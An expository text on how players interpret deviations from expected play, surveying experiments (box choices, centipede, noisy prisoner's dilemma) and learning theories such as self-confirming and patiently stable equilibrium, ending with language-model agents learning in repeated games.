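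An agent's prior over its partner's possible types can have lasting effects even when the agent learns quickly. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), an agent played 78 simple repeated games with priors computed in ten different ways. The agent's list of possible types always included the partner's true type, which it often identified within three to five rounds. The prior still affected the agent's long-run payoffs, because it influenced the agent's first moves and the partner adapted to them. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced this effect and sometimes increased it.

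### What if every type on the list is wrong?

Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list with each other. If a co-player deviates on 60 per cent of steps, the observer in the first example becomes almost certain that she is unreliable but keeps forecasting deviations on only 30 per cent of steps.

To notice the problem, the observer has to compare the leading type's forecasts with what has happened. Twelve deviations in twenty steps would be surprising even from an unreliable co-player, who deviates on about 30 per cent of steps and would reach twelve in only about one run in 200. But counting deviations would not expose a co-player who deviates on exactly every third step, since her overall rate is also close to 30 per cent. The observer would also have to check how the deviations are spaced.

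Albrecht and colleagues developed an algorithm that tests an agent's hypotheses about its partner while the two interact. It can combine several statistical features of the partner's behaviour into one measure, and it learns how that measure should vary if a hypothesis is true. In their experiments, the algorithm was highly accurate and needed little computation.

An agent that rejects every type on its list still has to predict the partner's next move. Some type-based agents build new types from what they observe during the interaction, but a single deviation gives them very little data for this.

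## Do people keep trusting the plan, and are they right?

An experimenter can measure whether one deviation makes another more likely if the first is clearly a mistake. This is hard to establish in most games, because a player who gives up money may be acting generously or hoping for something better later. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler avoided this problem in *Off-Path Beliefs* (2026) by having people choose between sums of money for themselves.

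### Picking the smaller sum

Two groups of 225 adults in the United Kingdom took part in the experiment online. People in the first group saw boxes, each containing two balls marked with amounts in pounds. In nine rounds they saw one box and picked a ball. In another 27 rounds they saw two boxes, picked one, and then picked a ball from it. At the end they received the amount on the ball they had picked in one randomly chosen round.

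For example, one box might contain £1.35 and £1.45, and the other £0.95 and £1.05. The best plan is to take the first box and then the £1.45. Taking the second box is an off-path move, but the right choice afterwards is still the £1.05. The same box could appear on its own, after a good first choice, or after a bad one, so the experimenters could compare how often people chose the smaller amount from it in each case.

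People picked the smaller sum in 2.37 per cent of the one-box rounds. When one of two boxes had a better top prize, they picked the other box 5.73 per cent of the time. After that mistake, they picked the smaller sum nearly 13 per cent of the time, over 10 percentage points more often than in the one-box rounds. After picking the better box, they did so only 1.8 per cent of the time, about a seventh as often as after a mistake. The 10-point increase is based on roughly 340 first mistakes, so it has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way.

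Gonçalves and colleagues explain this as a *selection effect*. Most people never picked the smaller sum. Those who did so in the one-box rounds were also more likely to pick worse boxes and smaller sums later, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.71. Someone who has just picked the worse box is therefore more likely than average to be error-prone. These real choices show the mixture of reliable and unreliable co-players described earlier. A brief lapse of attention could also cause two mistakes in a row, but it would not explain why the same people had made mistakes in earlier rounds.

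Each extra pound that people gave up in their first mistake, by picking the worse box, also raised the rate of second mistakes by about 23 percentage points. First mistakes that cost very little hardly raised it at all.

Some of the bad first choices may have been deliberate attempts by people to protect themselves against their own later mistakes. People picked the worse box more often when its smaller sum was higher than the better box's. For example, someone might prefer a box with £1.35 and £1.45 to one with £0.45 and £1.65. That preference would make sense only if they had more than an 18 per cent chance of picking the wrong ball, but the mistake rate for a single box was never above 4.44 per cent.

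### What observers expected

The second group predicted the first group's choices, and more accurate predictions gave them a better chance of a £3 bonus. For each pair of boxes, they first estimated how likely a participant was to pick each box. They then estimated, for each box, how likely someone who had picked it was to take each ball.

| Mistake | Actual rate | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
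| Smaller sum, one box only | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| Worse of two boxes | 5.7% | 17.0% |
| Smaller sum, after the better box | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| Smaller sum, after the worse box | 12.7% | 18.5% |

On average, the observers expected too many mistakes in every case, even after a first mistake, but they reacted too little to the first choice. Their average forecast was less than one and a half times as high after the worse box as after the better one, while the actual rate was seven times as high. They underestimated the risk of a second mistake only when the first was costly. The paper's estimates imply that this happens when choosing the worse box means giving up more than about 70 pence. At £1, about 25 per cent of people would make a second mistake, while observers would expect about 19 per cent to do so.

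To measure the reaction separately from this general pessimism, Gonçalves and colleagues used Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

log(odds of a mistake after seeing the move) = β₀ × log(odds before) + β₁ × log(likelihood ratio of the move).

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the first choice was among people who went on to make a mistake than among those who did not. Someone who knows these frequencies and updates by Bayes' rule has β₀ = β₁ = 1. The estimates were 0.97 for β₀ and 0.11 for β₁, so observers gave the first choice about one ninth of the weight they should have. If a choice should have multiplied the odds of a mistake by ten, observers multiplied the odds by about 1.3. They gave even less weight to bad first choices than to good ones.

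Gonçalves and colleagues call this *selection neglect*, the failure to consider that the people who reach a particular situation may not be typical. But the observers did not know the true frequencies. Those who thought everybody was equally prone to mistakes were right, given that belief, to ignore the first mistake. The regression does not distinguish them from observers who knew that people differ and failed to take it into account.

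Twenty-nine of the 225 observers gave the worse box a probability of zero every time. Gonçalves and colleagues call them *perfection believers*. When asked about someone who had already picked the worse box, they put the chance of a second mistake at about 0.4 per cent, almost the same as their forecast for a single box. Someone who treats deviations as isolated slips should answer this way, but the actual rate of second mistakes was about thirty times as high as their estimate.

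People who had thought a bad first choice more likely also reacted more when they saw one. Those who gave the worse box an average probability of 20 to 30 per cent reacted most, raising their forecast of a second mistake by nearly 8 percentage points. Observers who took longer to answer tended to expect more mistakes, perhaps because people first imagine others choosing perfectly and need some thought to see how they might go wrong.

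The observers were not playing against the people they judged, and they made forecasts for both boxes without seeing which one a person had picked. A player who faces a real surprise might think harder about it, or might have less time to think.

### Kindness in the centipede game

Most evidence from actual play comes from games where a deviation can have many causes. In the centipede game, backward induction tells Ann to leave at once, but in experiments with long versions of the game people often stay for several moves, as Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) note in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*

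Each time a player stays, the total the two can share increases. In the four-move version described earlier, the total is 1 if Ann leaves immediately; 2, 4 or 6 if a player leaves at the second, third or fourth move; and 8 if nobody leaves. Staying may therefore be a kindness. Suppose Ann values each unit Bob receives at w units of her own and is certain that he will leave at his next turn.

- At move 1, leaving is worth 1 to her and staying is worth 2w, so she stays if w is above 1/2.
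- At move 3, leaving is worth 3 + w and staying is worth 2 + 4w, so she stays if w is above 1/3.

An Ann with w = 0.6 therefore stays both times without making a mistake. If Bob works out why she stayed at move 1, he should expect her to stay again. Even if he cares only about his own payoff, he should then stay at move 2 and leave at move 4.

Ghosh and colleagues cite two similar explanations for what people do in the laboratory. Nagel and Tang (1998) suggest that players may think their opponent is an altruist, and McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) suggest that players may suspect the opponent's real payoffs differ from the money on offer.

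Some experimenters, including Wang in a 2023 study, have asked players of the centipede game directly about their beliefs. Gonçalves and colleagues conclude from this and related work that people's behaviour after a surprise depends on what they infer about the other player's type or preferences. This suggests that players learn from deviations in the centipede game, but it does not show whether they would also learn from a move that could only be a mistake.

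### A computer that stays in the game

Ghosh and colleagues replaced the other player with a computer. They told participants that in each game the computer made the best reply to some plan it expected them to follow, and that it did not learn from earlier games. Fifty students each played 48 games, shown on screen as a marble dropping through trapdoors. The computer often stayed in the game at its first move when backward induction prescribed leaving.

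In the main games, the computer played Ann and the participant played Bob. One was a version of the four-move game from earlier sections, and another was a centipede game that differed from it only in two of the computer's payoffs.

| How the game ends | Computer's payoff, four-move game | Computer's payoff, centipede game |
|---|---|---|
| Computer leaves at move 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Computer leaves at move 3 | 2 | 3 |
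| Participant stays at move 4 | 4 | 4 |

As in the earlier versions of these games, a participant who reasons by forward induction should respond to the computer's first move by staying in the four-move game, expecting the computer to stay again, and by leaving in the centipede game, expecting the computer to leave at move 3.

The overall results seemed to fit this reasoning. Of the 50 participants, 42 stayed at least as often in the four-move game as in the centipede game. But participants also played a shortened version of the four-move game that began with their own first turn. With no earlier move to interpret, a player using forward induction would leave. Only six participants stayed more often in the full game than in the shortened one, while 24 stayed more often in the shortened one.

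Ghosh and colleagues suggest that participants may have been thinking about the computer's attitude to risk. At move 3, the computer could either gamble on getting 4 or take a certain payoff, which was 2 in the four-move game and 3 in the centipede game. A participant who looked only at these payoffs might expect it to gamble more readily in the four-move game. This would explain the difference between the games without any inference from the first move, so the researchers did not consider their results conclusive evidence of forward induction.

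Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?*, ran a second experiment with another 50 participants. They changed the payoffs so that the two games were identical from the participant's first turn onwards and differed only in what the computer had given up at the start. They report a statistically significant difference between the games in the direction that forward induction predicts. The difference came from the 14 participants who clearly left more often in the centipede game. Five did the opposite, and 31 behaved much the same in both.

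The participants' explanations were mostly about risk. The researchers judged that 40 of the 50 described taking risks themselves, and that 39 expected the computer to take risks. Many were not puzzled by the computer's first move and assumed it was trying for a larger prize.

Participants were sometimes kind even when playing against a computer. In two of the games, the participant's last move affected only the computer's payoff, and 40 per cent of these moves gave it the higher amount. One participant said that "even against the computer it felt wrong" to do otherwise.

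These games make it hard to tell whether people keep trusting a plan after a deviation, because most participants may never have expected the backward-induction plan. In the shortened four-move game of the second experiment, the backward-induction choice is for the participant to leave immediately, but only 13 of the 50 did so in more than half of the rounds. The others may have stayed after the computer's surprising move for the same reasons they stayed when there was no surprise.

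### Giving up a sure payoff

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) also tested forward induction with games like Ann and Bob's concert game. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, they let one player choose between a certain payoff and playing the game. This option changed how people played, but the results gave only limited support to forward induction. Part of the effect came from offering the option to just one player, which made one outcome stand out. If only Ann has an option, Bob may think of her favourite concert first, without working out what she gave up by going In.

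A concern for fairness can also lead people away from the forward-induction outcome. In the concert game, staying Out gives Ann and Bob 2 each, while going to Chopin together gives them 3 and 1. If Ann dislikes unequal payoffs, she may stay Out even if she knows that Bob would interpret In correctly. *An Experiment on Forward vs. Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2016) found that a rival theory by Harsanyi and Selten explained choices in another outside-option game much better than forward induction did. Theories of fairness, with settings taken from simpler experiments on sharing money, also predicted that forward induction would play no role in that game.

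Being first to move may matter in itself. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007), in *Forward induction and entry deterrence*, studied a market in which an existing firm and a possible entrant could each pay part of their costs in advance. By forward induction, this option should remove the existing firm's usual advantage. In the experiment, though, the existing firm ended up with the market to itself three times as often as the entrant, possibly because many players believed the first mover had an advantage and should therefore win.

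In *burning money* games, a player can publicly throw away some of her own payoff before the main game. One example is the concert game with the outside option replaced by a chance for Ann to burn 1 unit first. If she doesn't burn it, she can expect at least 3/4 by choosing her best concert, whatever she believes about Bob. If she burns it and then goes to Mozart, she gets at most 0. Burning therefore makes sense only if she plans to go to Chopin, so Bob should join her there, which leaves her with 2. But if burning would get her 2, she should decline to burn only if she expects more than 2, which she can get only at Chopin. In theory, then, having the option is enough to get Ann her favourite concert without using it.

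Huck and Müller (2005) tested this idea in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages* and found that people burned money only about 6 per cent of the time. The first mover gained an advantage when the experimenters presented the game as a sequence of moves, but not when they presented it as a table. She gained a similar advantage in a control game where she chose between two identical options, so her choice could not reveal anything about her plans.

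A later experiment used pictures and practice rounds to make the game easier to understand, and first movers burned money in 37.5 per cent of rounds. After burning money, they were more likely to get the outcome they preferred. Burning did not help when the first mover could not know which key would burn the money, so people treated a deliberate sacrifice differently from an accidental one.

### Defections that may be accidents

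In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, experimenters can create accidental deviations at a known rate. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play in pairs. In each round, a player could either give up 2 points to give the partner 3 to 8 points, depending on the version of the game (cooperate), or leave both scores unchanged (defect). After each round, the pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another.

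In most versions, a computer reversed each player's chosen move with probability 1/8. Players knew this rate and knew when their own move had been reversed, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was intended.

| Behaviour | With accidental reversals | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | 63–77% | 13–42% |
| Returned to cooperating after a breakdown | 18–33% | 6–28% |
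| Used a strategy that looks back more than one round | 65% | 28% |

The first two rows cover only versions in which the payoffs could support cooperation. Many players said they gave a partner "the benefit of the doubt" after one defection. Fudenberg and colleagues call this *leniency*, and define *forgiveness* as a willingness to cooperate again after punishing a partner.

The most common cooperative strategies were lenient, meaning that they did not punish a single defection. With *tit-for-two-tats*, a player defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row, and cooperates again as soon as the partner does. A variant punishes for two rounds instead of one. Other players were lenient but not forgiving. They waited for two or three consecutive rounds containing a defection, then defected for the rest of the game. In the versions of the game where the payoffs could support cooperation,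 cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies were lenient.

A simple calculation helps explain why waiting can make sense. Suppose a fifth of partners intend to defect every time, the rest intend to cooperate, and one in eight moves is reversed. A defection is then seven times as likely from a partner who intends to defect, and a cooperative move is seven times as likely from one who intends to cooperate. After one defection and one cooperative move, the two cancel out, and the chance that the partner intends to defect is still a fifth.

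| Partner's moves so far | Chance that the partner always intends to defect |
|---|---|
| One defection | 64% |
| Two cooperative moves, then one defection | 3% |
| Two cooperative moves, then two defections | 20% |
| Two cooperative moves, then three defections | 64% |

So after a good start, one defection is very likely to be an accident. Even a more suspicious player might give a partner another chance. In the version with the highest benefits, a player loses 2 points by cooperating with someone who defects, while mutual cooperation earns each player 6 points a round. Leniency is therefore not direct evidence of what players believe about the partner.

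Selten's assumption that slips are independent held for the computer's reversals, because the experimenters programmed them that way. In the box experiment, participants made the mistakes themselves, and those mistakes were much less independent. Giving someone the benefit of the doubt is therefore safer when accidents have a known external cause than when they come from the person's own carelessness.

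Players could also exploit others' leniency. Some said they cooperated in the first round and then kept defecting, hoping their partners would blame the reversals for these defections. Others defected first and then switched to cooperation. In the version with the lowest benefits, where players cannot sustain cooperation in equilibrium, the most profitable strategy was to defect every time.

More frequent accidental reversals reduced cooperation. With the highest benefits, players cooperated 78 per cent of the time without reversals and 82 per cent when the rate was 1/16, but only 59 per cent when it was 1/8. FORRT's atlas of replications lists Camerer and colleagues' 2016 replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* as successful.

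Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the Thought That Counts*, repeated this design with one change, letting players see what their partners had intended. Most players then responded only to intentions and used simpler strategies with shorter memories. Cooperation rose to about the level seen in games without accidents. When cooperation was especially valuable, some players forgave an attempted defection if an accident had turned it into a good result for them. The shorter memories suggest that people look back over several rounds in the ordinary noisy game partly to work out what a partner meant to do.

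In the 2012 experiment, a substantial number of players always defected, even in versions where this earned them little. Always defecting would have been the best reply if most other players had done the same, but they did not. Fudenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that players had not finished learning how others behaved, although most had played with about ten partners.

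## Does learning teach players what happens after a deviation?

The people in these experiments had little practice, but more experience might not correct their mistakes, because players learn only from what happens. Once play settles into a routine, the histories outside it stop occurring, and a wrong belief about them can last indefinitely.

### Beliefs that experience never tests

Suppose Ann and Bob in the concert game each come from a large population, and a different pair meets every evening. All the Anns believe that a Bob would choose Mozart, so they stay Out and get 2. But every Bob would choose Chopin, because he would take In as a sign that Ann wanted to hear it. An Ann who went In and chose Chopin would get 3. The Anns never discover this, because they never go In and so never see what a Bob would do.

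Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined the kind of stability this example has. In a self-confirming equilibrium:

1. each player's strategy is a best reply to her beliefs about the others' play; and
2. those beliefs are correct along the path of play.

Players may hold wrong beliefs about off-path histories without seeing anything that contradicts them, as the Anns do about Bob in the example. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such beliefs "superstitions". They find the same kind of error behind a well-known warning in macroeconomics that a government may misjudge the effects of one policy if it relies on data gathered under another.

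Someone who only watched the Anns stay Out could not tell this pattern from the Nash equilibrium in which the Bobs really would choose Mozart. With three players, wrong beliefs can also produce outcomes that cannot occur in any Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann and then Bob can each keep or break an agreement, and each gets 1 if both keep it. If either breaks it, Carol, who doesn't know which of them did, awards a prize of 3 to one of them and the other gets nothing. Ann keeps the agreement because she thinks Carol would reward Bob, and Bob keeps it because he thinks Carol would reward Ann. At least one of them must be wrong, but they won't find out as long as both keep the agreement.

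In a Nash equilibrium, Ann and Bob would both know the probability p that Carol rewards Ann. Ann would keep the agreement only if 3p were at most 1, and Bob only if 3(1 − p) were at most 1. No p satisfies both conditions.

Self-confirming equilibrium also does not account for what players know in advance about each other's payoffs. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that players could use this knowledge to predict their opponents' play, and that Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine defined a "rationalizable" version of the concept in 1999 to include it. In the concert game, knowing Bob's payoffs would not be enough to correct the Anns' beliefs, because either concert can be a sensible choice for him.

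### Deviating in order to learn

An Ann who expects to play many more times might go In just to see what happens. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that all Bobs would choose Chopin and a 90 per cent chance that all would choose Mozart. Going In once would show her which is true. If the Bobs choose Chopin, she gains 1 on every later evening, so the expected gain from going In once is 0.1 for each evening she has left.

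| How she finds out | Expected payoff that evening | Cost compared with staying Out | Later evenings needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In, then C | 0.3 | 1.7 | more than 17 |
| In, then M | 0.9 | 1.1 | more than 11 |

Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022), in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*, study populations of players who reason like this. Each player lives for a random number of periods and meets a new opponent in each one. Newcomers replace those who leave. They start with beliefs that rule out no pattern of play, so Bayes' rule always applies. Where play settles depends on the players' lifespan and patience:

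- Short-lived players have little time to learn and mostly act on the beliefs they started with.
- Long-lived but impatient players learn what happens on the path but may never learn how others respond to deviations. They can settle on any self-confirming equilibrium that avoids weakly dominated strategies, which are strategies that some alternative never does worse than and sometimes beats.
- Long-lived and patient players experiment enough to rule out everything except Nash equilibria, at least if they see how each of their games ends.

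Clark and colleagues call the outcomes in the last case *patiently stable*. Even in that case, players experiment mainly when they are new and spend most of their lives choosing what seems best.

Selten did not specify what causes trembles, his small error probabilities. Experimentation provides a cause, because some newcomers in a learning population are always trying things out. They deviate deliberately, and how often they do so depends on what they hope to learn and how much payoff they give up to learn it.

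### An experimenter's next move

The two rows of the table also predict what Ann does after she goes In as an experiment. Either choice shows her what Bob does, and M gives her a higher expected payoff if she expects him to choose Mozart. Bob should therefore choose m against such an Ann. He would be right to expect M, as he would after a slip, even though she went In on purpose.

Forward induction gives the wrong answer here because it uses only one evening's payoffs. It rules out "In, then M", which can be rational for Ann if she will play again.

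Clark and colleagues prove that this can happen in a similar game, where player 1 can stay Out or enter in one of two ways, In1 or In2. Player 2 picks L or R without seeing which way player 1 entered.

| How the game ends | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays Out | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 enters by In1, player 2 picks L | −1 | −1 |
| Player 1 enters by In1, player 2 picks R | −1 | 1 |
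| Player 1 enters by In2, player 2 picks L | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1 enters by In2, player 2 picks R | −5 | −1 |

Under forward induction, player 2 interprets any entry as In2 and plays L, because In1 is always worse for player 1 than Out. Player 1 would then enter with In2. But a newcomer who thinks the probability of L is below 4/7 loses less by experimenting with In1 than with In2, and learns just as much. If most entrants do this, player 2's best reply is R, and experienced players in player 1's role stay out.

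The concert game meets the conditions of their more general theorem. Out is Ann's only best reply to m, m is Bob's best reply to M, and M is Ann's better choice if she has chosen In and expects m. The theorem covers only games in which nobody moves twice, but Clark and colleagues also show that merging a player's consecutive moves doesn't change which outcomes are patiently stable, so "In, then M" can count as one move. The Out equilibrium is therefore patiently stable for some starting beliefs.

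Other starting beliefs could undermine it. An Ann who thinks Bob is more than 25 per cent likely to choose Chopin (c) would prefer C once she is In. If most experimenters held that belief, the Bobs who met them would learn to choose c.

Clark and colleagues give a second reason why learning need not lead to forward induction, which is that players may see too little to find out that nobody uses a bad strategy. In their example, players 1 and 2 can each stay out or enter, and player 2 has two ways of entering. One way always gives her a lower payoff than the other and reveals nothing more, so no rational player 2 uses it, even as an experiment. Player 3 has a reply that deters entry but would be a mistake against the better way of entering. She sees player 2 enter only when she meets a player 1 and a player 2 who are both experimenting. This is rare because player 2 seldom gets to use what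 an experiment would teach. Most people in player 3's role therefore never see evidence against their initial belief that an entrant would choose the worse way, and they keep using the reply that deters entry.

Clark and colleagues know of no definition of forward induction, among the many proposed, that comes with a theory of how players arrive at equilibrium beliefs. They add that none explains why players should keep believing in the equilibrium, or in each other's rationality, after a deviation. Learning does sometimes lead to predictions similar to those of these refinements, as in signalling games, where an informed player acts and an uninformed one responds.

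### Who experiments most?

If trembles are experiments, players with more to gain from an experiment should tremble more often. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, turn this idea into a refinement. They compare two players, i and j, and a strategy for each, s for i and t for j. Player i is *more compatible* with s than j is with t if the following holds:

> If strategy t is optimal for player j against some pattern of play that gives every strategy positive probability, then strategy s is strictly optimal for player i against every such pattern in which the players other than i and j play as they do in the first.

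A *player-compatible equilibrium* is a limit of equilibria with trembles, as in Selten's theory, but the trembles must follow these rankings. If i is more compatible with s than j is with t, then i must tremble onto s at least as often as j trembles onto t. Every finite game has such an equilibrium.

In one of their examples, players on two sides choose whether to be Active. Active players form links with all the Active players on the other side, and some players have a higher cost of forming links than others. Suppose, for example, that each side has one low-cost player, with a cost of 3 per link, and one high-cost player, with a cost of 4. Each player gets a benefit of 8 from a link with one of the two players on the opposite side and 2 from a link with the other.

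If everyone plans to be Inactive, a player considering being Active has to judge who on the other side might be Active as an experiment. Low-cost players are more compatible with being Active, so they experiment at least as often as high-cost players. If low-cost players are also the valuable partners, a link is worth at least 5 on average, which is more than either player's cost, so everyone wants to be Active and the all-Inactive equilibrium fails. But if high-cost players are the valuable partners, a link may be worth as little as 2 on average, and the all-Inactive equilibrium can survive.

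Selten's perfect equilibrium and Myerson's proper equilibrium do not separate the two cases, because neither compares how often different players tremble.

Fudenberg and He derive their restriction from learning, both for players who experiment optimally and for players who use a simpler rule that favours options they know little about. The derivation covers games in which nobody moves twice and trying one strategy reveals nothing about the payoffs of another. It does not cover the concert game, because if Ann chooses M she also learns what C would have earned. The restriction therefore helps an observer work out who is likely to have deviated, but the learning argument behind it does not cover what that player will do next.

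### When do learners reach backward induction?

In another game that Clark and colleagues discuss, three players move in turn, and each can drop, which ends the game, or pass.

| How the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 drops | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 drops | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 3 drops | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone passes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

By backward induction, everyone passes. But it is also patiently stable for players 1 and 2 to drop, while player 3 would pass if she got the chance. Player 1 correctly expects player 2 to drop, and player 2 drops because she thinks player 3 is less than 50 per cent likely to pass. Player 2 could test this belief by passing, but she almost never gets a turn, because player 1 passes only when occasionally experimenting. Learning the answer would therefore be of too little use to her to justify the test.

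Patient players in this game therefore learn what follows one deviation, but may never learn what would follow a second. A player 2 who knew player 3's payoffs could work out that player 3 would pass, but the learners in this model do not start out certain of those payoffs.

Clark and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if players choose complete strategies in advance and see each other's strategies afterwards. Player 2 then learns without experimenting that player 3 would pass, so she plans to pass, and player 1 learns this in turn. When players live long enough, only the backward-induction outcome remains, however impatient they are. The theorem covers perfect-information games in which nobody is indifferent between two endings and nobody moves twice on any path. It doesn't cover the four-move game, because Ann moves again after her deviation. It also assumes that players see complete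 strategies, but in most situations people see only what others did.

Evolutionary models can also lead to backward induction. Sergiu Hart showed in 2002 that it is the only stable outcome of selection and mutation when mutations are rare and populations are large. In his model, each decision in the game has its own population, much as Selten gave each decision its own agent. If a population is large enough, a few mutants keep reaching even the unlikely histories, so selection can act on what players do there.

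### Predicting the path and nothing else

The learners discussed so far meet a new opponent each time. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who face the same opponents in every round of an endlessly repeated game and use Bayes' rule to learn each other's strategies. Their starting beliefs must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive probability to anything that can happen under the strategies the players actually use.

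*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper on AI agents that learn by prediction, restates the main theorem. If players always choose a best reply to their beliefs, their forecasts of future play eventually become accurate, and their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game.

The forecasts need to be accurate only for the path that play follows. Suppose Ann and Bob cooperate in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Bob considers two plans for Ann equally likely: tit-for-tat and *grim trigger*, which cooperates until either player defects, including Ann herself, and then defects forever. Under both plans Ann cooperates in every round so far, so after a thousand rounds Bob still considers them equally likely, although all his forecasts were correct. If Ann now defects once by accident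 while Bob cooperates, his observations don't help him predict whether she will return to cooperation, as under tit-for-tat, or defect forever, as under grim trigger.

Wrong beliefs about what happens after a deviation do limited harm in these repeated games. Because each player knows her own payoffs and sees all past actions, any pattern of play that such beliefs support is also the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this does not hold in general when agents must also learn their own payoffs. An agent may believe that any departure from its current behaviour would be catastrophic, and so never depart and never collect the data that would correct the belief.

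John Nachbar showed that players often cannot both learn and best-respond at every possible history, including histories off the path of play (reviewed in Kang 2026, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*). In 2022 Thomas Norman avoided this problem for most games by requiring accurate forecasts and good replies only on the path of play.

### Surprised players who still believe in rationality

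*Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Imperfect Feedback* (Battigalli and Bordoli, 2022) adds strategic reasoning to this kind of learning. The players repeat a game forever and may see only part of what happens each time. They are rational and have common strong belief in rationality, so they believe each other to be rational for as long as the evidence allows.

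A player in this model can still be surprised, because she may have expected one rational strategy and met another. But since all players are rational, no surprise contradicts the assumption that they are. She revises her belief about which rational strategy her co-player is using and still expects him to play rationally.

Battigalli and Bordoli then assume an *observational* grain of truth, meaning that after some date, each player gives positive probability to what she will actually observe. If players care only about the current period, play converges to self-confirming equilibria in which everyone expects the others to use strongly rationalizable strategies. The equilibrium may change from one period to the next.

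In the concert game, strong rationalizability leaves only "In, then C" for Ann and c for Bob. Impatient players who reason this way go to Chopin on the first evening and have nothing to learn about it. In Clark and colleagues' model, players in Ann's role can instead end up staying Out, because the players start with some doubt about whether others avoid bad strategies and are patient enough to find "In, then M" worth trying. Battigalli and Bordoli's argument also depends on players never failing to carry out their rational plans. If they sometimes did fail, a surprise could be evidence against rationality.

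### Language models that sample their beliefs

Kang applies the theory of Bayesian learning to AI agents built on language models. Such a model normally produces its answers by random sampling, so it may not pick the best reply to its beliefs as a whole. Kang describes its behaviour as *posterior-sampling best response*, in which the agent randomly draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy, according to the probability it currently gives each, and plays a best reply to it.

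If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this lowers the agent's payoff by at most the probability that two hypotheses drawn independently from its beliefs differ. If the agent assigns probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent to two hypotheses, the limit is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. The loss goes to zero as the agent becomes sure of one hypothesis. Kang proves that, under certain assumptions, play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium along almost every path that occurs, though agents may still disagree about histories that play never reaches.

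The sampling result requires that the agent choose among a finite list of strategies that includes the opponent's true one, and that the agent can learn from experience to tell the true one from the rest. Every strategy on the list must also give every action at least some minimum probability. Kang suggests adding a small tremble to each strategy. Since the true strategy is on the list, the opponent must then actually tremble, even after it has settled on a best reply.

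These added trembles affect how the agent interprets a deviation. Suppose every move has a minimum probability of 1 per cent and two strategies on the list prescribe cooperation. Each gives defection a probability of 1 per cent, so if the opponent defects, their relative odds do not change, and the agent forecasts the next move from the same two strategies as before. If "always defect" is also on the list and gives defection 99 per cent, its odds against the others rise 99-fold. But if its starting probability was 1 in 10,000, it rises to only about 1 per cent. So whether such an agent treats a defection as a slip depends on which strategies its designer listed and how likely the agent thought each one was beforehand.

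Kang tested three ways of prompting Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, in five repeated games. Two copies played each other for 200 rounds, 20 times per game. The results below are for rounds 161 to 180. In the second experiment, each copy's prompt described a cooperative plan and told it to strongly expect its opponent to follow that plan.

| How the model chose | Actions fitting some equilibrium | Actions fitting the plan in the prompt |
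|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0–64.5% | 0% in all games |
| By predicting the next move and replying to it | 100% in all games | 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, 0% elsewhere |
| By posterior sampling, looking ahead | 87.8–100% | 92.5–98.0% |

Looking ahead clearly helped the copies follow a plan that is beneficial only in the long run. But the scores count the moves the plan prescribes while everyone cooperates, so they do not test its instructions after a deviation. In the second experiment, the prompt supplied the copies' initial beliefs about those instructions.

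### Actions an agent never takes

Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that predict their own actions as well as everything around them. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. It picks an action by comparing what it expects to follow from each one. But if it has learned its own habits so well that it is certain it will cooperate, it gives defection probability zero. The probability of any outcome given defection is then 0/0, which is undefined, as in Bob's question about In.

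Their solution, called a *conditional completion*, uses a sequence of models that give every action positive probability and converge to the agent's actual model. The forecast after an action the agent never takes is the limit of these models' forecasts. Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition for sequential equilibrium uses the same kind of limit.

The choice of sequence can determine what the agent does. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator nothing. Both copies expect to cooperate. Here are two ways to complete that belief, with ε shrinking to zero:

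| Probabilities in the sequence | Forecast if the agent defects | Payoff it expects from defecting | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate 1 − ε, both defect ε | the copy defects too | 1 | cooperate |
| Both cooperate 1 − ε, only this agent defects ε | the copy still cooperates | 3 | defect |

Meulemans and colleagues use the first sequence to show that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium for agents that reason in this way. If an agent believes there is a probability x that its copy will defect along with it, it expects 3 − 2x from defecting, so it cooperates if x is above one half. While both copies cooperate, neither gets any evidence about x.

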